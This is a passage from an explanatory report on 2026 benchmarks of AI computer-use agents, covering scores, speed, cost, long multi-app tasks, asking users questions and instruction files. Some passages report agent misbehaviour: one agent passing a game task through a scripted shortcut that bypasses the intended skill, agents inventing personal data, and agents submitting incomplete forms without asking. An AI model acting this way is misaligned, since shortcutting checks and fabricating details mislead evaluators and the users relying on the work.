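That figure probably overstates the waste in successful attempts, because it also includes a penalty for failed ones. The 2.7 is the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, divided by its efficiency score, 15.6%. In the efficiency score, a success counts for less if it takes extra steps. For example, finishing in 12 steps when 6 would do counts as half a success. The score is then reduced again according to how many steps the agent used on tasks it failed.

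By September 2026 the best agents were much faster. Aggarwal and colleagues ran all their agents on identical virtual machines and began timing when the agent received its instruction. Some of their results on the 50 OSWorld tasks are below. The scores include partial credit, and the averages include failed attempts.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Time | Actions | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
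| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | 38 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | 24 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | 19 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | 20 | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 s | 54 | $0.50 |

The students' median time was 112 seconds. The comparison with the agents is inexact because the agents' times are means and the 50 tasks come from a set that excludes tasks that need the internet. A few slow tasks raise a mean more than a median, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the agents. The fastest accurate agents now seem to be about as quick as newcomers, but a practised user who already knows which menu to open may still be faster on a six-click task.

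Agents also still use more actions than the minimal human sequences, although nobody counted the students' actions. They partly make up for this by sending several actions together. Astra sent its 19 actions in about six batches. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per response at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

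A person paid $30 an hour would earn about 93 cents in 112 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did a task for 11 cents. But the user also has to write the request, check the result and redo any failures, which could easily use up the saving on a two-minute task. Price is also a poor guide to a model's success. On *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.4% at $0.51 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% at $9.56.

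An agent can take longer to finish a task when it reasons less. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and scored 33.6%. At the medium setting, it took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%, because it spent fewer steps repeating actions that had already failed. Faster screenshots can also slow an agent down. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time Astra's computer spent carrying out actions and returning images from about 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, but the average task time rose from 90 seconds to 99. In one attempt, the screenshot arrived before the "Save As" window had opened, and almost six seconds passed before Astra asked for another.

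## Tasks that take a person hours, across several programs

Most OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes. The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026, take a median of about 1.6 hours, and almost 70% take more than an hour. At launch, the best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks. By September, Anthropic was reporting about two-fifths for a newer model, but it had altered the test, so the two figures don't show exactly how much agents improved.

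### How the developers built the tasks

The developers wanted tasks that were long because each step depended on earlier ones, so a hundred unrelated edits to one document would not qualify. They also wanted the agent to have to search for information, because in a real job the facts are usually spread across files, websites and old records, and the person asking for help does not list them all.

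A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and experiments with the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but took a lot of effort, while questionnaires produced few usable ones. Tasks written by a language model tended to come with unrealistic files and combine unrelated operations. The final tasks are therefore careful imitations of professional work, mostly by people outside the profession, so a score on them is only a rough guide to how an agent would do in a particular job.

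About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or online services. Live websites change over time, block automated visitors and keep histories that nobody can reset, so the developers built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. They also gave the simulated computer's owner a consistent set of records, so that a payment in the bank account matches the receipt in the inbox.

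In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. In one that involves purchase orders, a chat message replaces a rule the agent had been following while it is handling a request, and a later correction revises the spending limit and vendor rules. Six tasks, which overlap with these ten, test whether the agent asks for help when it should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user. In one task, the agent fills in an application for a DS-2019, a form needed for a US exchange visa, but the financial evidence is missing. Weaker agents submitted the form incomplete instead of asking for the evidence.

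The grader checks an average of 27 points per task, all in the final state of the computer, so the agent can do the work in any order. Grading a long task leaves many opportunities for error, so the developers had a coding agent write tests for each grader, and two people independently did the whole task. Several leading agents then attempted it, which exposed loopholes and valid solutions that nobody had anticipated.

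### An expense claim from start to finish

Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, quotes the request for the expense-claim task: "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." The agent has to find the other information it needs to submit the claim.

The agent starts with the employer's reimbursement guide open on the screen. The guide gives the account codes for different kinds of expense and the documents the employee must upload. Next the agent needs evidence of what the trip cost. The receipts and electronic tickets are in the user's email, and the matching charges are in the bank account. Some receipts are cluttered, so the agent has to work out which figure to claim, and it can check that figure against the bank record. The form also asks for personal details that appear in neither place. These are in an earlier claim, which the request doesn't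 mention, so the agent has to think of looking there.

During this work, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent has to notice it and reconsider decisions it has already made. If the email moved the end of the trip by a day, for example, the agent might have to correct the daily allowance, the total and the attached receipts. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before continuing. Finally, it attaches the supporting documents, reviews the form and submits it.

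A patient person could do any one of these steps, and so could most of the agents, but it is difficult to get all of them right in the same claim. Claude Opus 4.7 read the rules on account codes and compared the bank charges, but the claim it submitted had errors in the allowances and attachments. The website accepted the claim, so the agent received no warning. Checking the finished form against the guide and the receipts would have been the obvious way to find the errors.

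### Results at launch

The agents in the launch tests worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps per task. The table shows the results of *OSWORLD 2.0* for the June release. The first three models used batched actions. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the strict completion rate.

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
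|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $136 |

Opus 4.8 completed about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5 and only two or three more than Opus 4.7. With 108 tasks, luck could account for much of its lead over Opus 4.7 and some of its lead over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also cost more than twice as much per attempt as Opus 4.7.

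MiniMax M3 completed only five of the 108 tasks, presumably some of the easiest, so its low price in the last column does not apply to the other 103. At $30 an hour, a person would earn $48 in 1.6 hours. An attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about half as much, but seven out of eight attempts left something wrong or unfinished.

GPT-5.5's strict completion was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. More reasoning seemed to help, but it took many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per task, and according to the developers, each percentage point above its score took another 25,000 to 30,000. However, this compares models from different companies, so it doesn't show how much any single model would gain from using more tokens.

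Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models in this analysis completed any longer task. Each of these groups contains few tasks, so the exact cut-off is unreliable, but the decline is clear. On the longest tasks, the agents usually fell well short of finishing. In a related analysis, 76.3% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours had an average partial score below 30% across five models.

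### Higher scores on different versions of the test

AI companies have reported much better results since June, but on several versions of the test. The launch results come from the 24 June release. A second release, on 8 August, changed some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset of the August release, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the August release but modified the tasks and grading. OpenAI mentions Anthropic's changes in a footnote and uses Claude results from the official settings in its own table.

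The table below lists the main results. The figures from Anthropic's September launch are taken from Vellum, an AI software company that reproduced them, and the results from Snorkel AI, Simular, Meta and Google come from Steel.dev. A dash means the source gives only a partial score.

| System | Who ran the test | Version | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
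| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | Not stated | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | August, offline subset | – | 65.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August, offline subset | – | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark's developers | August, offline subset | – | 70.2% |
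| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August, modified | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August, modified | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 5 appears three times, with partial scores from 68.3% to 75.4%. Steel.dev also lists 70.6% from Anthropic's original launch of the model. The scores from these runs differ by more than the scores of many of the models do. Strict completion varies even more, from 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run to 39.6% in Anthropic's modified one.

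Several smaller choices also make the scores harder to compare. OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning setting, and Google reports the best of three runs, whereas Anthropic's original figure for Opus 5 was an average of five runs. The AI judge may also differ, since the developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and some later runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

Two older models give a rough idea of how much Anthropic's altered test raised scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 appeared on 24 July, before the August release. According to Steel.dev, the card gave partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5. The September table lists them at 75.4% and 72.9%, about five and seven points higher. If Fable 5.1 gained a similar amount, it would have scored around 71% to 73% on the earlier version, about the same as GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset. This correction is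 crude, but it suggests that these figures give no good reason to rank Fable 5.1 above Astra.

The improvement since June is still real. In Anthropic's July figures, Opus 5 scored about 15 points higher than Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, measured a strict completion rate of 31.4% for Opus 5 with the same 500-step limit and batched actions, about one and a half times Opus 4.8's rate in the launch tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains over Fable 5.

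OpenAI did not publish a strict completion rate for GPT-6 Astra. The other systems with partial scores between 66% and 73% completed 28% to 36% of tasks, so Astra probably completed around a third, though its rate could differ from those of systems with similar partial scores.

Costs have fallen as well. Simular reports $15.70 per task for Sai, or about $56 per completed task, compared with $351 for Opus 4.8 at launch. Simular is another of the benchmark's co-authors and was testing its own product, so an independent test would be useful.

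The newest models have no comparable scores yet. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 had an entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard for this benchmark in late November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces better computer use with fewer output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improved vision, lower prices, and output up to 30% faster than the previous version's.

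### What the two scores imply together

Fable 5.1's strict completion of 41.7% is much higher than its partial score of 77.9% would predict if it met each checkpoint independently and with the same probability, *p*. If every task had 27 checkpoints, such an agent's partial score would average *p*, and its chance of completing a task would be *p*<sup>27</sup>. It would complete only 0.1% of tasks if *p* were 78%, 6% if *p* were 90%, and about 44% if *p* were 97%.

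By this calculation Fable 5.1 should have completed about one task in 800, but it completed roughly 45 out of 108, so its missed checkpoints must be concentrated in some tasks, while others have none. The completed tasks account for 41.7 of its 77.9 points. The other 36.2 points come from the 58.3% of tasks it did not complete, on which it averaged 62%, equivalent to missing about ten checkpoints out of 27. In June, Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on the tasks it did not complete, equivalent to missing about fifteen.

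These averages cover a wide range. GPT-5.5 scored zero on about a fifth of the tasks in June. On the tasks where it earned some credit but did not finish, it averaged about 54%, so an attempt that falls short usually leaves much more to fix than one or two details.

Two things probably contribute to the clustering. Some tasks may require a skill the agent lacks, such as precise geometry. In others, one mistake may spoil several checkpoints, as when an agent misses the email in the expense claim and then gets the allowance, the total and the attachments wrong. A single attempt at each task isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Trying again could help a user in the second case but would waste money in the first.

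The two scores can move in opposite directions. In the results Steel.dev lists for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the higher of two reasoning settings raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered strict completion from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

The value of half-finished work depends on the job. In one task, agents had to use FreeCAD, a program for designing physical parts, to reconstruct a support bracket from an engineering drawing. Their brackets looked reasonable but had the wrong dimensions. A partly correct bracket may not fit anything, whereas an expense claim with the right receipts and one wrong code could save its owner most of the work. The partial score gives credit in both cases, so it's probably too high for the bracket and about right for the expense claim.

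### Short tasks in sequence

The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* differ from those in OSWorld in more than length. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of length more directly by joining existing OSWorld tasks into chains of two, three or four. It uses the original graders and changes the instructions only to add file locations.

Many OSWorld tasks would ruin the next one, for example by closing a program it needs. The researchers first used software to rule out such combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked whether each remaining chain of tasks could plausibly come from one person's session, and rejected 9 of 389. The final set has 347 chains built from 189 different tasks.

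Siu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.5 on two versions of every chain. The agent received the instructions either all at the start or one at a time, with the desktop staying as the agent had left it between instructions. In both versions, the overall limit was 75 steps per task, and no agent completed more than 31% of the chains.

Some decline is inevitable, because an agent has to succeed at every task in the chain. Leading agents at the time completed about 80% of OSWorld tasks. If success on one task had no effect on the next, such an agent would complete 64% of chains of two, 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four, or about 52% overall, since the three lengths are roughly equally common. The best result was well below this, so chaining tasks seems to make agents worse at each one. This evidence is only suggestive, because Siu and colleagues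 did not measure how often their agents completed the same 189 tasks separately, and the agents attempted each chain only once.

Receiving the tasks one at a time improved completion for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly both ways. Part of this improvement may come from the grading. When the agent received all the instructions at once, the graders checked the computer only at the end, so a later task could undo an earlier success. When the tasks came separately, each grader ran as soon as its task was over, so later damage didn't count.

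The way agents failed also depended on how they received the instructions. With all the instructions at once, most failures came from imprecise files, such as a document that was close to what the user requested but not exactly right. With separate instructions, agents more often made scattered progress or stopped putting in effort on the later tasks. Faults in the test's setup caused only 3% of the 320 failures the researchers examined, so they can't explain the low scores.

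### Professional work with any tools

Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, uses long professional tasks but puts less emphasis on operating software through the screen. The agent can use a command line, write code, search the web and contact online services directly. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam have graphical software as their listed main tool. OpenAI reports scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5.

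In July Steelman Labs reported a best result of 26.2% on this test. The top score in OpenAI's September table is more than double that, but the difference is poor evidence of how fast agents are improving. Fable 5, which was already available in June, scores 48.7% in the same table, so the July figure was either out of date or based on a different version of the test or a different way of scoring it. The September results can be compared with one another, since they appear in one table.

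They are also only indirect evidence about computer use. A model might do well on Agents' Last Exam because it writes good code or has professional knowledge, even if it can't navigate an unfamiliar program.

### Whether computer use is "solved"

In July 2026 Steelman Labs concluded in *Computer use is far from solved* that agents were unreliable, slow and expensive, and that it was easier for people to do the work themselves. Its evidence included Opus 4.8's 20.6% strict completion rate and the 26.2% result on Agents' Last Exam. Two months later the education writer Leon Furze argued almost the opposite in a post titled *Computer Using AI is Solved*.

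Strict completion has since risen above those numbers, to around 30% in runs by other organisations and 41.7% in Anthropic's. Steelman Labs had also predicted that larger models and more tokens would be a dead end, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks in about half the time. GPT-6 Astra is a general model and doesn't use the separate mouse-control system that Steelman Labs proposes. Such a system could still be useful, but the existing approach evidently had more room to improve than the company thought.

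Steelman Labs also argued that agents use most of their computation on seeing and clicking, with little left for the task itself. The behaviour analysis in *OSWORLD 2.0* supports this only in part. Locating things on the screen was the most common activity, but it took up only 15.5% of the agents' effort. Working out how tools behave took 13.8%, and extracting information took 12.8%. Expense claims require a lot of information extraction, which faster mouse control would not remove. Waiting made up another 13.9% of actions, and faster control might help more with that.

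At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed," according to Fortune (2026). The timings support this for many jobs, since Astra takes about 40 minutes on tasks with a median human time of 1.6 hours. But OpenAI gave only a partial score for those tasks. If Astra leaves something wrong in two out of three, the user must also spend time finding and correcting the errors, which could take a few minutes for an expense claim and much longer for an engineering drawing.

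It is too early to call tasks of this length solved. In the most favourable published run, the best agent left more than half of the tasks unfinished, and a user would not know in advance which ones. Steelman Labs was right about this, although its figures are now out of date.

It is much less clear how far agents are behind people. The benchmark's main results don't include a human completion rate. Two people did each task to check it, but they were looking for faults in the task and could help correct them. Someone seeing a task for the first time would also make mistakes. By the earlier arithmetic, a person who got 97% of the checkpoints right, with errors scattered at random, would complete only 44% of the tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.7% completion rate could therefore be closer to an ordinary newcomer's than it looks. However, the newcomer would fail through small slips, while the agent misses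 about ten checkpoints when it fails a task.

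## Adapting to an unfamiliar program, user or workplace

A new employee may do poorly at first simply because nobody has told them things that everyone else in the office knows. An agent starts almost every task in this position, lacking several kinds of local context.

| Kind of local context | Example | How an agent can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | An employer's guide gives conference air fares the account code 10120 | Read the guide |
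| Unwritten conventions | New slides should match the fonts and layout of the old ones | Study earlier work |
| The user's records and preferences | The tip the user usually leaves on a food delivery | Search the records and work out the pattern |
| Unfamiliar software | A control with no label or an unclear one | Try it and see what changes |
| Language and country | The receipts are in US dollars but the claim is in Hong Kong dollars | Read the form, or ask |

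Information about an unfamiliar program, user or workplace enters the agent's context window as text or images, and the agent can use it for the rest of the task. The model itself doesn't change, so the agent has to learn the information again next time unless the harness saves it.

Reading documents takes the least effort, but the agent has to know which ones matter. Exploring folders and old records can turn up facts that nobody mentioned, but it takes extra steps. Trying things out shows how a program behaves, but it may also send an email or overwrite a file. The agent has to ask about facts that only the user knows.

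### Hidden, conflicting and changing information

*OSWORLD 2.0* tags its tasks with ten kinds of difficulty, such as conflicting sources. To find out which kinds caused failures, its developers labelled attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, giving each attempt a separate label for every difficulty in the task. "Handled" means the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it. "Blocked" means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" means it never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut.

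GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by running a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The developers labelled this "untested" because the success didn't show whether the agent could react to a moving screen. The changing rules in the purchase-order task "blocked" MiniMax M3, which found most of the early rules but missed a late approval and altered a row it should have left alone.

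By these labels, the four weakest areas were unstated facts (43 tasks), many items to track (43), conflicting sources (39) and changes during the task (10).

The purchase-order task suggests why. When the manager changes the rules partway through, for example by raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000, the agent has to notice the message and work out which completed lines of the form are now wrong. These lines are harder to spot than a misplaced click, which often shows up in the next screenshot, because they look the same as correct ones.

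The plain scores give a different ranking. Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 50.4% on tasks with unstated facts, 48.0% on tasks with conflicting sources and 43.2% on tasks that follow a tutorial. GPT-5.5 scored 47.3%, 51.4% and 37.5% on the same groups. Both agents fully completed three of the ten tasks that change partway through, a higher rate than their overall one. The developers argue that the labels are more informative because plain scores include failures unrelated to the tagged difficulty. This is reasonable, but each agent attempted each task only once. The labels are good evidence that hidden and changing information causes many failures, but weaker evidence that it is harder for agents than everything else.

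### One person's desktop

An agent running personal errands depends heavily on the user's own records. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Linux desktop of Michael Scott, the office manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. He is logged in to 17 websites that imitate services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase, and he has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders. The records are consistent with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank account, calendar and boarding passes.

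The 184 tasks are based on requests from the online community around OpenClaw. Some are simple actions, such as sending a colleague $100. Others require the agent to combine records, for example to work out whether Michael can afford two trips taken a month apart. Every agent could use both the screen and a command line, and an AI judge checked each attempt against a list of criteria.

| Model | All criteria met | Partial score | All criteria met, tasks with seven or more apps |
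|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that involve a single app, almost twice its rate on tasks with seven or more apps. It was surprisingly good at inferring habits, completing 82% of the 11 tasks that depended on an unstated pattern, such as Michael's usual tip, but only 54% of the 13 that depended on a single recorded fact. These groups are too small to show that patterns are easier than recorded facts, but the results suggest that the model's main difficulty is gathering information from many places and acting on all of it.

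The agents rarely made up personal details. Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations for failed criteria and found that 31 involved invented data, compared with 354 that involved an agent stopping too early and 323 that involved an agent not using an app it should have used. The OpenAI models accounted for 235 of the 354 early stops.

The test may be easier than real use because Michael Scott is famous. A model's training data may cover his friends and colleagues, but it would not cover an ordinary user's. However, all six models are now some way behind the best, so current agents would probably score higher.

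### Learning an environment without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small game-like environments, each divided into levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. With no instructions or stated goal, the player has to discover what the actions do, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

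The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A system could score 79% by finishing every level with about 12% more actions than the baseline, or by being efficient on most levels and failing a few.

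The baseline comes from tests in which ten members of the public tried each environment. For each level, it is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. At least two of the ten solved each environment, which is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve them all. A given person might well fail some of them.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table shows results on the environments that the foundation keeps private for testing models.

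| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Harness adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

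The September result is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and is slightly lower than the 66% Forlini reported at the model's launch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the score for Fable 5.2 in his post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Some of the rise may come from changes in the set-up. At launch, the test carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn and gave it no tools. The later standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep, which could help it remember what it learns about a game.

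Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one environment without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. On another environment, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grid well enough, and that a strategy people design for particular games may not carry over to new ones. It therefore ranks models without harnesses made for the test.

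In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general approach. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public environments this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. The method seems to have helped a great deal without any change to the model, although the public games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

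The standard harness compares models more fairly because they all work under the same conditions. A user who wants to know what a product can do may learn more from the adapted harness, because products come with harnesses that suit their models. On this evidence, it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better at learning new environments.

Office software requires some of the same abilities, because an agent that opens an unfamiliar program has to test controls, observe their effects and revise its idea of how the program works. But office programs usually have labels and manuals, so general knowledge helps much more than it does in ARC-AGI-3. The games also pause until the player acts and often have an undo button, whereas an experiment in office software may affect other people. An agent also can't discover an employee's staff number by experimenting with a claims website.

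Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much being better at learning new environments helps with office work. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold, although the newer harness may explain part of the rise. The partial score on the offline subset of OSWORLD 2.0 rose by only about seven points. The two scales are very different, so the comparison is imprecise. Still, if failure to learn new environments had been the main obstacle on office tasks, we might expect a larger gain on OSWORLD 2.0.

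### Instruction files and skills

Programmers often try to give coding agents the context they lack by storing written instructions with a project's code, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, but the results have been disappointing.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested how instruction files affected four coding agents repairing real software. The files made every agent take more steps and cost more. Files written by the project's developers raised success slightly and files written by AI models lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, tested their work more and explored more of the code. The files were poor general guides to a project, perhaps because an agent can learn most of what they contain by reading the code.

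A smaller study, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on up to 17 tasks, varying how the agents received information about the project, and found no measurable difference in how often they succeeded. The study could rule out an effect of more than 10 to 15 percentage points, but a smaller benefit is still possible. The agents mostly failed because they designed a feature badly or connected its parts incorrectly, and the project's real instruction file never turned a near miss into a success.

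Skills, which are packages of instructions for a type of work, have done better. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes them as including workflows, conventions and ways of using particular software. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without skills that people had prepared for its 87 tasks. Skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and harness, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

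Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the average success rate in SkillsBench by 1.3 points compared with having no skills, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills. *SkillGenBench* (2026) also warns that automatically generated skills are often unstable and can make performance worse. This is a problem for companies that hope an agent will study their documents and write its own skills.

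Skills probably helped agents more than instruction files did because they contained information the agents needed. People wrote the skills in SkillsBench to supply procedures useful for its tasks, while an overview of a code project mostly repeats what the agent can find by itself. If so, a list of account codes or approval limits should help an office agent more than a general description of the company. This is an extrapolation, because the two studies of instruction files were about programming.

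Guidance also helps only if the agent can follow it. Some tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* provide a video tutorial. Agents see a video as still frames, so they may recognise each visual effect but miss how long it lasts or how fast it moves, and more tutorials of the same kind would not fix this.

### Asking and guessing

Some information is available only from the user, and the agent has to decide whether to ask for it. Noticing that it is unsure is often harder than making that decision. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong cost centre, and the user would need 30 minutes to correct a wrong choice. Guessing would take up an average of six minutes of the user's time, so a question that takes one minute to answer is worthwhile. Guessing might be better if the mistake were easy to fix. Even a small doubt could justify a question if the agent is about to make a payment that nobody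 can reverse.

Opus 4.7 did this well in the visa task in OSWORLD 2.0. It noticed that the student's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and asked for a new one before submitting the application. The new certificate had the same account number and deposit date and was in a hidden folder with a random name, so the agent questioned the replacement too. However, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed just one of the six tasks that test this ability.

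*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 74 web tasks. An AI model played 44 characters, including experts, older people, students and busy managers, and rewrote each request in the character's words. An agent could ask the simulated user up to five questions but could not see the original instructions.

Nine models met an average of 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rewritten requests. Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score. Requests from experts led to the best results (50.4%) and requests from older people to the worst (40.2%).

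The researchers looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 cases where the rewritten request led to a lower score. Only a small share happened mainly because people left out details and the agents failed to ask for them.

| Main cause of the lower score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
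| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

The agents asked only 609 questions in total, fewer than one for every five attempts, and only 24% of them were about a requirement that the user had left out.

Forcing an agent to ask questions didn't help. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On original requests that required an action, such as sending a message, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user's answers added conditions that were not in the instructions. Showing Astra a profile of the user didn't recover the loss either. Its score fell by 2.7 points on tasks that required finding information and rose by 2.8 points on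 those that required an action, though the rise was small enough to be chance.

The results probably overstate how badly the agents served these users. The graders still used the original instructions, so an agent lost points if it obeyed a user who wanted to review a job offer before it went out. In another respect, the test may be too easy. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people replaced the simulated users of an older benchmark. The people gave less complete information at the start, so agents may need to ask real users for details more often.

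Requiring an agent to always ask a question therefore seems less useful than requiring it to check in particular risky situations, such as before it spends money or when two records disagree. Better questions would also not fix the largest cause of failure, because in about 60% of these cases the agent had the information and still made a mistake.

### Other languages and countries

There is much less evidence about interfaces in languages other than English. An agent that knows a program in English may have to find the same command under a translated name, in a menu with a different layout. It may also have to read 03/04 as 3 April in one country and 4 March in another, and a mistake can go unnoticed because both are valid dates.

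Changing the language of an agent's instructions but not the software's doesn't test whether the agent can use an interface in another language. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks across several programs, includes instructions in different languages, but its desktop is designed mainly for one interface language. The paper says that testing on other interfaces is still necessary.

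*MPR-GUI* (2025) introduces a more direct test, using matching phone screenshots in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. The screens differ only in language, so if a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Thai, the language is probably the cause. The test covers only reading the screen and choosing actions, so it can't show whether an agent would complete a whole task in a given language.

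MiniMax M3's poor results on unfamiliar versions of Linux in OSWorld-Pro give some reason for concern about translated interfaces, which also change the labels and sometimes the direction of the text. A company should therefore test an agent on the language version it uses before relying on scores from English software.

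## Keeping track of information during and between long sessions

An agent that reads an employer's account codes at the start of a task still needs them when it reaches the claim form, perhaps two hundred steps later. By then the harness may have removed the page with the codes to make room for newer screenshots.

### How quickly a context window fills

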